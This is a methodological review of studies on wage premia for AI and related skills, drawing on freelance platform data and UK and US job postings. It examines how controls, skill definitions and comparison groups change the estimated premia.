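Manca (2023), in *Six questions about the demand for artificial intelligence skills in labour markets*, estimated premia from millions of online postings in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Manca used language-processing algorithms to measure how closely the skills in each occupation resemble AI skills, rather than sorting postings into AI and non-AI. According to Green and colleagues, the occupations with the most similar skills offered premia of 4% in Australia and New Zealand and more than 10% in the United States. Postings with skills closely related to AI also offered higher pay in all five countries.

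Manca's US figure and the 11% premium measure different things, so the first does not confirm the second. Manca's figure depends on an occupation's overall similarity to AI work, so statisticians who have never trained a neural network also count toward it. The 11% comes from comparing postings at the same firm. The gap between countries is more informative, because Manca used the same approach for each. It could mean that demand for AI skills was stronger in the United States, or just that technical occupations generally pay relatively better there.

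Green and Lamby examined whether the supply of AI workers had kept up with demand. To estimate the number of AI workers in each country, they multiplied employment in each occupation by the share of US postings for that occupation that required AI skills. For example, the share for software developers was 4.9%, so a country with a million developers would have 49,000 AI workers among them. Across all occupations, they estimated that the AI workforce grew from 0.07% of employment in 2011 to 0.34% in 2019, on average across the countries they studied.

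Between 2017 and 2019 the AI workforce grew by 63%, compared with 3% for employment overall. Its pay was high, with nearly half of those in the European countries in the top fifth of earners. But its hourly wages rose by 7%, compared with 9% for all workers. Green and Lamby conclude that supply may have been keeping pace with demand.

In the supply-and-demand model, a steady premium during a hiring boom implies that supply grew about as fast as demand, but these data contain no separate measure of supply. The estimated workforce grows whenever employers mention AI skills more often, even if nobody has learned anything new. Green and Lamby acknowledge that their method assumes existing workers have the same mix of skills that appears in new postings, and that no one has verified this.

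The wage figure has a similar weakness, because it is an average for whole occupations, weighted by how often their postings require AI skills. If the 4.9% of developers with AI skills got raises of 20% while all other developers got 7%, average pay for developers would rise by only about 7.6%, barely reflecting the larger raises for AI skills. Green and Lamby also point out that AI workers are more likely to receive shares in start-ups, which wage data leave out.

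In OECD surveys from early 2022, about half of workers who developed or maintained AI systems (47% in manufacturing and 50% in finance) expected their wages to increase after their employer introduced AI.

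## Freelance projects, 2014 to 2022: why a skill's price depends on the skills beside it

In the US postings of the 2010s, AI skills carried a higher premium for managers than for any other group, so the same skill can be worth more in one job than in another. Those postings are less useful for explaining why, because few stated pay and none showed how many workers had a skill. Freelance platforms record both, along with the skills each client asked for.

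Stephany and Teutloff used such records to study why some skills cost more than others. They concluded that a skill's price depends heavily on complementarity, which they measure by the number, variety and price of the other skills clients want with it. The final version of their paper appeared in *Research Policy* in 2024.

The data cover 49,884 projects that 25,170 freelancers in the United States completed between 2014 and 2022. About 85% of the projects took a week or less, everyone worked alone and remotely, and the median freelancer earned $25 an hour. More than half of the freelancers completed no more than two projects, so there are few chances to compare the same person's pay on different kinds of work.

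### A price for each of 962 skills

Most skills on the platform are too rare to price. Stephany and Teutloff priced the 962 that appear in at least 20 projects, about 22% of all skills.

Controlling for year, occupational category and experience can greatly reduce a skill's estimated premium. Projects that involve non-disclosure agreements pay 146% more than other projects on average, but only 11% more with the controls, presumably because lawyers, who charge high rates in general, do most of this work. Business coaching remains one of the most expensive skills on the platform, though its premium falls from 198% to 62%.

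Twenty projects is a small sample for estimating a skill's price. If the logarithm of hourly pay has a standard deviation of 0.6, an average over 20 projects has a margin of error of about 0.26 either way, which is more than the average premium for AI skills. The estimates for the rarer skills are therefore mostly useful when many of them are analyzed together.

Each regression also estimates the premium for one skill at a time, without controlling for the others. A project that requires both Python (a general-purpose programming language) and TensorFlow (a software library for building neural networks) counts towards the premium for each, so TensorFlow's premium includes some of what clients pay for Python. Azar and colleagues did control for the other skills in a posting, so their 11% is closer to the price of the AI skill alone. This is one reason it is so much lower than the freelance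 figures.

### A network of skills used together

To measure which skills go together, Stephany and Teutloff built a network of skills, linking any two that a freelancer used in the same project. The more projects two skills share, the stronger their link. They then removed links that were too weak to distinguish from chance.

The network can also relate skills that no project has combined. Suppose one client wants logo design and Adobe Illustrator, a drawing program, and another wants Illustrator and creative drafting. Logo design and creative drafting have no direct link, but they are close together in the network because both link to Illustrator.

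An algorithm then divided the network into seven groups, with many links within each group and few between groups. Stephany and Teutloff named them Finance & Legal, Software & Tech, Marketing, Design, Audio & Video, Writing, and Admin. The groups reflect how people use a skill, which can differ from how a catalogue would classify it. Microsoft Word, for instance, is in Admin rather than Software & Tech.

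The network gives three measures of a skill's neighbours, which are the skills linked to it. The first is their number. The second is their diversity, which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, of how often the skill appears with each neighbour. If a skill has four neighbours and appears equally often with each, the Gini coefficient is 0 and diversity is 1. If one neighbour accounts for 85% of the joint appearances and the others for 5% each, the Gini coefficient is 0.60 and diversity falls to 0.40. The third measure is the neighbours' value, which is the average premium of the three closest ones, corrected for the projects they share with the skill.

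### What predicts a high premium

Stephany and Teutloff then ran a second regression across the 962 skills, with each skill's premium as the outcome. The table shows the coefficients from the full version, which also controls for the seven groups. The last column converts them to percentage points, assuming natural logarithms.

| Influence | Measured by | Coefficient | What it implies for the premium |
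|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Number of workers with the skill (log) | −0.27 | Twice as many workers: 19 points lower |
| Demand | Number of projects that require it (log) | 0.20 | Twice as many projects: 14 points higher |
| Number of neighbours | Count of linked skills (log) | 0.08 | Twice as many neighbours: 6 points higher |
| Diversity of neighbours | 1 minus the Gini coefficient | 0.22 | Diversity up by 0.2: 4 points higher |
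| Value of neighbours | Corrected premium of the three closest | 0.76 | Neighbours' premium up by 10 points: 8 points higher |

All five coefficients are statistically significant and have the expected sign, but the paper's text overstates two of the effects. It gives the effect of 1% more workers as 27 percentage points and the effect of 1% more projects as 20. Both counts are in logarithms, so the correct figures are 0.27 and 0.20 percentage points.

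Supply and demand alone explain only 5% of the variation in premia. Adding the seven groups to the regression raises the share to 10%, then adding the number of neighbours raises it to 21%, their diversity to 39%, and their value to 46%. A skill's neighbours therefore predict its price much better than the counts of workers and projects do. Diversity adds the most, but because the measures overlap, adding them in a different order would change how much each contributes. More than half of the variation remains unexplained, and some of that must be noise from skills with few projects.

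The 5% is an unreliable measure of how much scarcity matters. The data contain only completed projects, so "demand" counts only the jobs that clients managed to fill. High prices also attract workers, which increases the supply of expensive skills and makes scarcity look less important than it is.

Clients also have no obvious reason to pay for diversity. A client who needs Python to clean up a spreadsheet gains nothing from Python's usefulness in robotics. Stephany and Teutloff point out that a flexible skill gives workers more options, so they can turn down low offers, which would raise the price. But the Flash case suggests that people should accept less to gain experience in a skill with a good future, which would lower the price. The positive coefficient could mean that the first effect is stronger, or that diversity is a proxy for something else, such as the difficulty of the work.

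### AI skills from Java to machine learning

Stephany and Teutloff started with a published list of keywords and labelled 42 of the platform's skills as AI skills by hand. Only about half of these appeared in enough projects to estimate a premium. Their average premium was 21%, compared with 8% for all 962 skills. Both figures are log points written as percentages, as are the headline figures for single skills, which run up to 40% for machine learning. The table gives the converted percentages for some skills, from the paper's appendix.

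| Skill | Raw premium | Adjusted premium |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 101% | 50% |
| TensorFlow | 107% | 46% |
| Cloud computing | 122% | 44% |
| Deep learning | 114% | 31% |
| Natural language processing | 102% | 21% |
| Data science | 66% | 19% |
| Python | 49% | 8% |
| C++ | 4% | 6% |
| Java | 29% | 5% |
| Image processing | 9% | −5% |

At the median rate of $25, a 50% premium is $12.50 an hour.

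The average premium depends a good deal on what counts as an AI skill. The list includes Java and C++, which most people use for things other than AI, and cloud computing, which is a way of renting computers. Six of the skills in the appendix name AI or one of its methods directly (machine learning, deep learning, TensorFlow, artificial neural networks, natural language processing and artificial intelligence), and their average premium is 31%. The usual 21% is therefore probably too low for AI specialists, at least on this platform and with these controls.

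Law and finance skills, rather than AI skills, took most of the top places by raw premium. Cloud computing was the only skill from the AI list near the top. The adjusted premium was 52% for patent law and 56% for international tax law.

AI skills score above average on every measure in the second regression. They have more neighbours than the typical skill, those neighbours are more varied and considerably better paid, and demand is higher relative to supply. Stephany and Teutloff "speculate" that this explains part of the premium, but they don't calculate how much.

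Python and Java had about the same premium in 2015–2018, but by 2019–2022 Python's had risen and Java's had fallen. Premia for deep learning and TensorFlow also rose, while those for statistics and A/B testing (trying out two versions of something, such as a web page, on different users) barely changed. In each case the ratio of projects to workers moved in the same direction as the premium. Flash's hourly price held up because workers left about as fast as the work did, but Java's workers evidently did not leave fast enough, since its ratio of projects to workers fell.

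These are only a few skills, chosen as illustrations, and splitting the sample in two leaves even fewer projects to estimate each price from. Stephany and Teutloff warn against applying the trend to the wider economy.

The University of Oxford (2023) was less cautious in its press release, which advertised salary increases of up to 40% from AI skills. Stephany and Teutloff call that kind of statement "problematic". They think their figures can be used to rank skills, for example deep learning above data analytics, but not to predict what a person would gain from learning one.

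### The same skill for different workers

The estimates so far give each skill a single price. Stephany and Teutloff next grouped freelancers by field and estimated the premium for each skill separately within each group. They assigned freelancers to the field that covers most of their skills, so someone with five marketing skills and two technical ones counts as a marketer.

Skills tended to be worth more to people from a different field. Software and technology skills, for example, were seven times as valuable to marketers as to technology workers, and ten times as valuable to finance and legal workers.

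Multiples like these can make a modest gap look enormous because they divide by a small number. If an additional technical skill raises a programmer's pay by 2%, a gain seven times as large for a marketer is 14%. A programmer who can't get a Python project can also probably find other software work that pays about as well, while a marketer has to go back to marketing rates. Part of the marketer's gain from learning Python may therefore come from access to better-paid work rather than from combining Python with marketing. The twelve occupational categories are too broad to rule this out.

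An earlier draft, released in September 2022 by Stephany, Teutloff and Vili Lehdonvirta, raises a more serious doubt. It used a sample of the same size but reported the opposite general result, that most skills were worth more beside skills of the same type. The main difference is that the draft used raw premia, while the final version uses adjusted ones. The adjusted figures are better because they compare more similar projects, but the finding still needs support from other data because it reverses when the measure changes.

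The draft also presented its result as expected, arguing that nearby skills should combine best. The same intuition underlies the final paper's example of a logo designer who learns brand strategy. If the theory can accommodate either result, neither result is a strong test of it.

Technical skills are the exception, because they were worth more to workers outside technology in both versions. In the draft, they were twice as valuable to marketers as to technology workers, and more than three times as valuable to administrative workers. It seems fairly safe to conclude that these skills are worth more outside technology, though how much more is uncertain.

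### Java for 3D designers

The idea goes back to an earlier project on "cross-skilling", or learning a skill from another field. In *When Does it Pay Off to Learn a New Skill?*, Stephany (2021) used the profiles of 14,790 Upwork freelancers from around the world to build a network of 3,480 skills, linking two skills whenever the same person listed both. The later network instead links skills that freelancers used together in a project.

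Stephany compared freelancers' asking rates, controlling for country, past earnings and the number of fields their skills came from. Knowing C++ added 52% to the median asking rate and Python added 23%. Java users asked for less than average. People with skills from several fields generally asked for more, especially at the top of the pay range.

3D designers who knew Java asked for more than twice as much as those who did not, while knowing Python made no difference to their rates. In data engineering (building the systems that store and move data), Python was worth more than Java.

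A 3D designer who programs in Java may well be building games or other interactive software, which is a different job from modelling furniture. The higher rate would then reflect the job, and another designer could not earn it just by taking a Java course. The groups are also small, and Stephany left data engineering out of a separate comparison because it had too few people. Although the study is about learning, it compares people who had a skill in October 2020 with people who did not, and does not follow anyone as they learn one.

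Stephany acknowledges this, and adds that the data did not include traits such as attitude and communication style. Following freelancers before and after they learned a skill would be much more convincing. Controlling for past earnings also removes part of a skill's effect, because people who have known a valuable skill for years have already earned more from it.

In *One size does not fit all*, a commentary published later the same year, Stephany adds that a worker's background affects how hard a skill is to learn as well as how much it raises their pay. Someone who knows one programming language can pick up another fairly easily because the logic is similar. The skill with the highest premium for a marketer may therefore also take a marketer the longest to learn, and none of the premia in these studies are adjusted for learning time.

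### Complementarity, or just well-paid bundles

Able freelancers tend to have many skills and to win complicated projects that pay well and require many skills. This alone could produce much of the pattern in the network. A project that lists ten skills gives each of them up to nine neighbours, compared with one for a project that lists two. If projects with long lists tend to be more difficult, skills with many neighbours will have high premia even if those neighbours add nothing to their value.

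Koll and colleagues control for the number of skills in a posting for this reason, but Stephany and Teutloff do not. They control for experience, partly to capture unobserved differences between workers, but a count of past projects is a weak measure of ability when most people have completed one or two. Their main reply is to concede that the study has "no real identification strategy" and shows only an association. Their abstract makes the stronger claim that a skill's value is "strongly determined" by complementarity.

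The second regression may also be circular, because it uses the prices of some skills to explain the prices of others. If machine learning and TensorFlow appear in the same well-paid project, its hourly rate raises both premia, so the two will be correlated even if neither skill's value depends on the other.

To address this problem, Stephany and Teutloff estimated how much of a neighbour's premium could be predicted from average pay in the shared projects, and kept only the remainder. Before this correction, neighbours explained a skill's premium better the more projects they shared with it, as circularity would produce. That pattern disappeared after the correction. The neighbours' premia then explained less of a skill's premium than before, but they still explained some of it, and the coefficient was still 0.70 in a regression that allowed more flexibly for differences between the seven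 groups.

The correction doesn't solve the problem of pricing one skill at a time. Suppose that Python adds 0.30 log points to a project's pay and that a charting tool adds nothing. Clients want Python in 60% of the projects that use the tool and in 10% of the others. Because the tool's regression leaves out Python, the tool's estimated premium is (0.60 − 0.10) × 0.30 = 0.15 log points, or 16%. Python is also worth 0.30 in projects that don't use the tool, so even after the shared projects are set aside, the tool still has a high estimated price and a high-priced skill beside it.

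In this example neither skill gains value from the other, yet the second regression would count them as evidence of complementarity. The large coefficient on neighbours' value is therefore weak evidence that skills complement each other. It shows that expensive skills are bundled with other expensive skills, which would be true even if each skill had a fixed price and clients added up the prices.

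A direct test would compare projects that require both skills with projects that require only one. Say a project that needs neither pays $25 an hour, one that needs only data analysis pays 10% more ($27.50), and one that needs only marketing pays 20% more ($30). If neither skill affects the value of the other, a project that needs both should pay 25 × 1.10 × 1.20 = $33. If it pays $36, the extra $3 is complementarity. The comparison of workers with different backgrounds comes closest to this test, but its general result reversed between versions.

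Complementarity in this stricter sense is still very plausible. Few clients would pay for a machine learning model from someone who can't program, so the skill is almost certainly worth more to someone who can. But the network study can't separate complementarity from the other reasons why well-paid skills appear together.

*Rebuilding Startups* (2026) provides some evidence from outside freelancing. The start-ups whose employees' skills complemented each other more, by the researchers' measure, also paid higher average wages. But the researchers assumed that complementary skills raise pay and used the link with wages to check their measure, so the result can't independently prove that assumption. Firms that can afford good people would probably have both higher wages and more complementary skills anyway.

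### Human skills beside AI skills in job postings

Freelancers work alone on short projects, so these records are a poor guide to the value of teamwork or resilience. Job postings are more informative about such skills. Mäkelä and Stephany (2024) analysed 12 million US postings from 2018 to 2023 to see whether employers who want AI skills also want skills like these, and whether they pay for them.

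Demand for skills follows a pattern similar to that in the freelance network. AI jobs were nearly twice as likely as other jobs to require resilience, agility or analytical thinking. According to the abstract of an earlier version, *Complement or substitute*, a doubling of demand for AI across industries went with a 5% increase in demand for complementary skills, including in jobs with no AI requirement. Demand fell modestly for skills that AI can replace, such as translation and basic data skills.

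Mäkelä and Stephany report a "significant wage premium" for skills such as resilience, agility and analytical thinking. According to the abstract of the earlier version of their paper, employers offer data scientists, for example, 5–10% more if they also have resilience or ethics skills.

Part of that premium may come from the job rather than the skill. A firm that asks a data scientist for ethics skills may be filling a senior post that involves difficult decisions and would pay more anyway. The estimate could also be too low, if firms assume that senior researchers have human skills and list them only for junior analysts.

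To show that human skills complement AI, a study would have to find that resilience earns a larger premium in AI postings than in comparable postings without AI skills. Even an accurate premium for data scientists alone can't show this, because resilience could add 5% in every kind of job.

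## UK job postings, 2016 to 2024: one labour market, several estimates

Estimates of the AI premium in UK job postings range from under 4% to 26%. The postings come from the same country and mostly the same years, so much of the difference must come from how researchers define an AI job and what they compare it with.

Bone and colleagues found the highest premium, 26% (converted from a coefficient of 0.23), using about eleven million postings that Lightcast collected between January 2018 and June 2024. García Lázaro (2025), in *Habilidades en inteligencia artificial y prima salarial en los mercados laborales locales*, found much smaller premia in 21 million postings that stated pay, also from Lightcast. Rony (2026), in *LLM Meets Job Advertisements*, used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to identify the skills in each advertisement.

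| | Bone and colleagues | García Lázaro | Rony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2018 to mid-2024 | 2012 to 2023 | 2016 to 2022 |
| What counts as an AI skill | Any of 157 catalogue entries | Any of 247 dictionary entries | GPT-4's reading of the text |
| Main controls | Year, region, industry, nine occupational groups, education, experience | Year, place, job title, number of other skills; professional jobs only | Occupation and region; only postings that mention computing skills |
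| Premium | 26% | 4% for all years, 9% for 2020–2023 | About 9% |

### Programmers, nurses and teachers in one group

AI postings in Bone and colleagues' data offer about 75% more pay than the average posting (around £50,000 against just under £30,000), a gap of 0.56 log points. With controls for year, region, industry, broad occupation and required experience, the coefficient is 0.26. Adding required education lowers it to 0.23.

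The regression uses only 899,160 of the eleven million postings because it requires both a salary and years of experience. Only 39% of postings state a salary, and about a fifth of those also state years of experience. Only about 5,500 of the postings used are AI postings. This is enough for a fairly precise average, but employers who state both pay and experience may not be typical of those hiring AI specialists.

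The controls are also coarse. Bone and colleagues sort all jobs into nine occupational groups, one of which, professional occupations, includes programmers, nurses and teachers. The industry control is weaker than it looks, because more than half of the postings with a known industry fall under administration and support services. Many of these come from recruitment agencies, so a machine learning engineer hired through an agency can be assigned to the same industry as an agency cleaner.

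Bone and colleagues also estimated the premium separately within 26 narrower groups, including these:

| Occupational group | AI coefficient | Postings that name an AI skill |
|---|---|---|
| Associate professionals, science and technology | 0.36 | 1.25% |
| Associate professionals, business and public service | 0.36 | 1.77% |
| Corporate managers and directors | 0.21 | 0.69% |
| Professionals, science and technology | 0.18 | 2.43% |
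| Professionals, business, media and public service | 0.16 | 0.90% |
| Teaching professionals | 0.05 | 0.47% |

Science and technology professionals are the most likely to need AI skills, but their premium is half that of associate professionals, one tier below. Associate professionals range from laboratory technicians to IT support staff, so an AI skill may simply identify the better jobs in that tier. The premium for managers, which was the highest in the US postings of the 2010s, is between the two.

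### What job titles take away

García Lázaro replaced broad groups with 545 professional job titles. The study treats each title in each travel-to-work area (a zone where most working residents also have their jobs) as a separate labour market, which gives 83,655 markets. It relates hourly pay in each market and year to the share of postings that name an AI skill. The coefficient is the pay gap between a market where every posting names an AI skill and a market where none does.

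| Controls | 2012–2019 | 2020–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.027 | 0.170 |
| Year and place | 0.055 | 0.181 |
| Year and job title | −0.004 | 0.082 |
| Year, place and job title | 0.007 | 0.086 |

Controlling for job title roughly halves the later premium, much as it did in the US postings. The two studies disagree much less when their comparisons are similarly broad. The 0.170 in the first row comes from a sample of only professional jobs, which makes the comparison about as broad as those Bone and colleagues made within professional occupations, where they found 0.16 and 0.18.

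García Lázaro finds no significant premium before 2020 once job titles are in the regression, but this estimate leaves out part of the premium. The regression separately includes the average number of AI skills that AI postings name, and each skill added 0.013 before 2020 and 0.009 afterwards. If that average is set to zero for markets without AI postings, a market where every posting names two AI skills paid about 3% more before 2020 and 11% more afterwards.

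The timing of the increase is uncertain too. García Lázaro links it to the spread of AI after the pandemic and the arrival of ChatGPT. But ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so only one of the four later years follows it. Bone and colleagues estimate yearly coefficients between 0.21 and 0.26 from 2018 to 2022, and 0.18 in 2023. They attribute a dip in AI salaries around that time to layoffs in the technology sector. If both studies are right, most of the increase happened before 2018.

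García Lázaro also gives pay gaps between postings with and without AI skills for single job titles, but some of the very large gaps rest on few postings. For computer vision engineers, who build systems that interpret images, the gap grew from £5 to £14 an hour, but 99.7% of the 353 postings in 2020–2023 named an AI skill, which leaves one posting for comparison. For developers who work with Salesforce, a customer database, postings without AI skills at first offered £8 an hour more, while in the later period those with AI skills offered £19 more. That later figure is based on only 40 postings. The estimate for Python developers is more reliable because the comparison group has nearly 90 postings, and their gap stayed at £6.

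### Getting from 26% to 9%

Rony's estimate of about 9% compares AI postings only with other postings that mention information and communication technology (ICT) skills, as about 55% of postings do. ICT skills carry a premium of about 7%, so a job that needs both would pay roughly 17% more than a job that needs neither (1.07 × 1.09 = 1.17). The 17% is only a rough guide because the two premia come from different samples, but it shows how much the estimate can depend on the comparison group.

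A similar calculation can lower Bone and colleagues' estimate of 0.23. Their AI postings list 15 or 16 skills, compared with about five in the average posting, and their estimate does not control for this difference. In García Lázaro's regressions, each additional non-AI skill is associated with an increase in pay of 0.004 to 0.006, so ten of them would account for about 0.05. Subtracting that from 0.23 leaves 0.18, and halving the result to adjust for job titles leaves 0.09, or about 9%.

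This calculation applies adjustments from one dataset to another, and the near-perfect match is partly luck. Still, ordinary differences in controls seem large enough to explain most of the gap between the UK estimates. None of the three studies uses firm fixed effects, which removed about a third of the premium that Koll and colleagues found for new skills in US postings. A UK estimate that compared postings from the same employer might well be below 9%.

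### Reading skills from text

The share of postings with an AI skill differs between these studies even more than the premium does. In information and communication, Bone and colleagues find a share of 2.8%, while García Lázaro finds 12% for 2020–2023. In manufacturing, the shares are 1.1% and 4.5%. The years and samples differ somewhat, but both studies start from Lightcast's catalogue of skills.

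García Lázaro's dictionary also covers robotics and autonomous driving, but these make up only 4% of its entries. It presumably includes some general programming tools too, because 97% of postings for JavaScript developers contain an AI skill by its definition, and JavaScript is mainly a language for web pages. Bone and colleagues' list is narrower but includes some odd entries, such as "Interactive Kiosk" and "Sorting Algorithm".

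The estimated premium can depend on both how broad the list of AI terms is and how coarse the controls are. Suppose that most professional jobs pay 100, ordinary programming jobs pay 110, and programming jobs that really involve AI pay 132. A strict list that tags only the real AI jobs gives a premium of 32% over most professional jobs, or 20% over other programming jobs. A broad list that also tags two ordinary programming jobs for every real AI job gives average pay of 117, and the premia fall to 17% and 7%. The estimates range from 7% to 32% even though the pay for each job is the same throughout.

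Requiring several AI skills per posting should remove many of the incidental mentions. When Bone and colleagues did this, the premium rose, but the number of AI postings fell sharply. A posting that names five machine learning tools is probably for a more senior job, so part of the increase may come from seniority rather than from cleaner data.

A language model can use context that a keyword list ignores, so it could, in principle, tell an advertisement for someone to build a machine learning model from one in which an "AI-driven company" is hiring a receptionist. Rony used GPT-4 "zero-shot", with instructions but no labelled examples. The model found AI skills in about 3% of postings, compared with under 1% in Bone and colleagues' data. GPT-4 may have recognised AI work that the catalogue misses, or it may have counted vague mentions of automation. The share alone doesn't show which, and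 a different prompt or a newer model could well produce a different share.

GPT-4 also tagged about 90% of postings as requiring interpersonal skills, and Rony estimates no significant premium for them. The comparison group is therefore the roughly 10% of postings that don't mention working with people, which are unusual and in some cases may just be short. A method that looked for a more specific skill, such as negotiation, would tag fewer postings and might find a premium.

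Ao, Horvath and colleagues (2022), in *Skill requirements in job advertisements*, compared methods of extracting skills, though for broad categories rather than for AI. They used about 1.16 million advertisements posted in 2018 on Reed, a large UK job site. Three of their methods search for keywords that experts have sorted into categories. One has five categories, such as routine manual and non-routine analytical work, another has ten, and the third is a European dictionary with 34.

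Their fourth method, a topic model called Latent Dirichlet Allocation, starts without a list of skills. It groups words that tend to appear in the same advertisements into topics, then gives each advertisement a weight for each topic. Ao and colleagues treated each topic as a skill and chose 24 topics because that number gave the most coherent groups of words.

Each keyword method explained about 20% of the variation in pay, while the topic model explained about 45%. Ao and colleagues prefer the topic model because they assume that a method that identifies skills better will explain more of the variation in pay. They concede that its topics are harder to interpret.

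That assumption is doubtful, because a topic model picks up any wording that correlates with pay. Advertisements for nurses share words such as "wards", "patients" and "shifts", and a topic built from those words identifies an occupation more than a skill. García Lázaro's regressions for 2020–2023 support this doubt. Adding job titles raised the share of pay variation they explain from 6% to 43%, about the same share as the topic model explains.

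Using a "machine learning" topic to measure AI skill would probably overstate the premium, because the topic would also include other vocabulary from well-paid technology jobs. If topics were used as controls instead, they would work much like job titles and shrink the premium for a separately measured AI skill.

### "Worth more than a master's degree"

Bone and colleagues' best-known result compares the premium for AI skills with the premia for degrees. The University of Oxford (2025) announced a premium of 23% for AI skills, against 13% for a master's degree and 33% for a PhD. These figures are again log points, which convert to 26%, 14% and 39%.

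All three estimates come from a single regression, which compares postings that differ in one respect at a time. The AI coefficient compares postings with and without an AI skill that have the same education requirement. The master's coefficient compares postings that require a master's degree with postings that have the same AI status but state no education requirement. The two premia add together, so a posting that asks for both an AI skill and a master's degree has a combined premium of 0.36.

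The master's coefficient also misstates the value of a master's degree. Only about 12% of ordinary postings state an education requirement, and many of the rest are surely for jobs that graduates fill. Suppose graduate jobs pay £36,000 and other jobs £26,000, a difference of 38%. If half of the postings that don't mention education are for graduate jobs, those postings average £31,000, and a posting that names a degree appears to pay only 16% more. Degrees therefore look less valuable than they are when employers leave them out of postings for graduate jobs.

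Postings are less likely to omit AI skills, because an employer who needs a machine learning specialist can hardly leave machine learning out of the advertisement. But many people who get these jobs have degrees the posting didn't ask for, so the regression can't show what someone without a degree would earn after learning the same skills.

A separate regression on AI postings alone finds almost no pay premium for a master's degree (a coefficient of 0.03) and none for a PhD (zero) when it does not control for experience. With the control, the master's premium is 0.09, which is hard to distinguish from the 0.12 in postings that require neither AI nor green skills. The PhD premium is 0.11, still much smaller than the 0.35 in those other postings.

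Bone and colleagues conclude that employers reward skills and experience instead of formal education. University pay may also explain their result for PhDs, since many posts that require a doctorate are at universities, which pay less than industry. They raise this explanation only for green jobs, but it could apply to AI jobs too, because education has one of the highest shares of AI postings in their data. Their PhD category also includes professional doctorates, so the PhD result for non-AI jobs may partly reflect well-paid clinical work.

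The Oxford announcement goes further, stating that science, engineering and technology jobs requiring AI expertise offer salaries three times higher than those requiring only a degree. This figure probably comes from the estimates for associate professionals in science and technology, where the AI coefficient is 0.36 and the degree coefficient is 0.11. The AI premium is about three times the degree premium, but a salary with the AI premium is only about 28% higher than one with the degree premium.

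The World Economic Forum's *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages, job quality* (2026) bases career advice on the comparison, suggesting that short, targeted training can sometimes raise wages more than a degree. Bone and colleagues' data do not track the pay of people who took a course. The postings show what employers offer for jobs that need AI skills, usually alongside more than a dozen other skills, and a short course would supply only some of the skills required.

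### Fewer degree requirements

The share of AI postings that state an education requirement fell from 36% in 2018 to about 31% in 2023, which is the 15% relative decline that Bone and colleagues report in their abstract. Over the same period, AI postings grew by 21% as a share of all postings. Bone and colleagues see this as a sign of skill-based hiring, in which employers short of candidates stop insisting on degrees.

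A change in the mix of jobs could produce the same decline. Suppose 50% of AI postings for research jobs ask for a degree, compared with 15% of those for marketing jobs. If marketing grows from 40% to 54% of AI postings and research makes up the rest, the share asking for a degree falls from 36% to 31%, even though no employer has changed its requirements. Even after the decline, AI postings are far more likely than ordinary ones to ask for formal education.

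If shortages explain the premium, it should be higher where employers want AI skills more. Bone and colleagues find that, across occupations and years, the premium is about 0.10 log points higher when the share of AI postings is one percentage point higher. But one would also expect growing demand to cause shortages, and the premium was no higher in occupations where demand had grown over the previous two years. The link between the share of AI postings and the premium comes mainly from a few professional and associate professional occupations where AI skills are both common and well paid. Incidental mentions could also contribute to it, since a tagged posting in catering, for example, is more likely to refer to ordering kiosks than to neural networks.

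## US job postings, 2020 to 2024: skills for building AI and skills for using it

Koll and colleagues compared US postings from the same employer, using data from 2020 to 2024, which none of the UK studies did. They estimated separate premia for skills used to build AI and skills used to apply it.

They mainly wanted to know whether employers pay more for skills of any kind that have recently appeared in job postings, from social media marketing to cloud computing. AI skills are one group among these.

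### What counts as a new skill

A skill counts as new if fewer than 1% of the postings that ask for it from 2010 to 2024 fall in the first two years. The share would be about 13% if employers had asked for the skill equally often in all fifteen years. Requests for TikTok took off around 2020 and requests for ChatGPT in 2022, so both count as new, while Microsoft Office does not.

Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026) use the same definition in *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) discussion note that shares three authors with the paper. They explain that the calculation uses each skill's share of a year's postings. Growth in the number of online postings therefore can't make an old skill look new.

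In Lightcast's catalogue, 2,046 skills pass the test and appear in at least 100 postings. About 9% of the 53.4 million postings in the wage regressions list at least one of these skills, and those postings list an average of 2.5.

A skill counts as "new" here if it is new to job postings, even if it has existed for years. The new skills for elementary occupations, such as cleaners and labourers, include telecommunications devices for the deaf, which are decades old. They also include POCO, a C++ code library, presumably because the skill-extraction software made an error. In Germany, milling cutters and industrial dishwashers were among the fastest-growing new skills of 2024. Entries like these probably pull the estimated premium toward zero.

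Koll and colleagues started from a list in Stanford University's annual AI Index when they had ChatGPT pick out the AI skills. Jaumotte and colleagues report using GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in its family, for this step and describe its instructions. AI-developer skills, such as the software libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow, were to exclude general software development. AI-user skills, such as ChatGPT or the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, were to exclude general software with only a weak link to AI.

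Despite these exclusions, the AI group looks broad. The new skills for managers are mostly tools for data analysis and cloud computing, such as Tableau, Power BI and Amazon Web Services, and Koll and colleagues describe many of them as AI-related. Jaumotte and colleagues find an AI skill in almost 5% of US postings by the first half of 2025, and in less than 1% only before 2015. Green and Lamby, using an older list, still found less than 1% in 2019.

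In 2024, about half of the US postings with an AI skill listed only AI-user skills, a quarter listed only AI-developer skills, and a quarter listed both.

### From 6.5% to 2.4%

The estimated pay premium for any new skill depends on whether the regression controls for the firm, and on whether it controls for occupation, industry and county separately or for each combination of the three.

| Controls for occupation, industry and county | No firm control | Firm | Firm in each year |
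|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 6.5% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Combined | 3.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

A regression with separate controls treats an occupation's pay advantage as the same everywhere. Suppose marketing managers earn 50% more than the average worker nationally, and San Francisco pays 40% more than the average county. The regression predicts that a marketing manager in San Francisco earns 2.1 times the average (1.5 × 1.4). If software companies there pay marketing managers 2.5 times the average and also list new skills more often, the difference looks like a premium for new skills. Combined controls remove this apparent premium by comparing marketing managers in San Francisco's software industry only with each other.

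In log points, the combined controls alone remove almost half of the original premium, and firm controls alone remove a third. Together they remove 63%, less than the sum of the two, because high-paying firms tend to be in high-paying industries and places. Letting each firm's pay level change from year to year makes hardly any difference, so the premium doesn't come from firms that raised everyone's pay in the year they started asking for new skills.

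Even the strictest version doesn't quite compare identical jobs, because the occupational group for software developers includes both software engineers and data engineers. The regression also controls for firms and occupations separately, which assumes that a high-paying firm pays all its staff the same percentage above the market. As in the earlier US estimates, a firm that pays only its engineers above the market can still inflate the premium.

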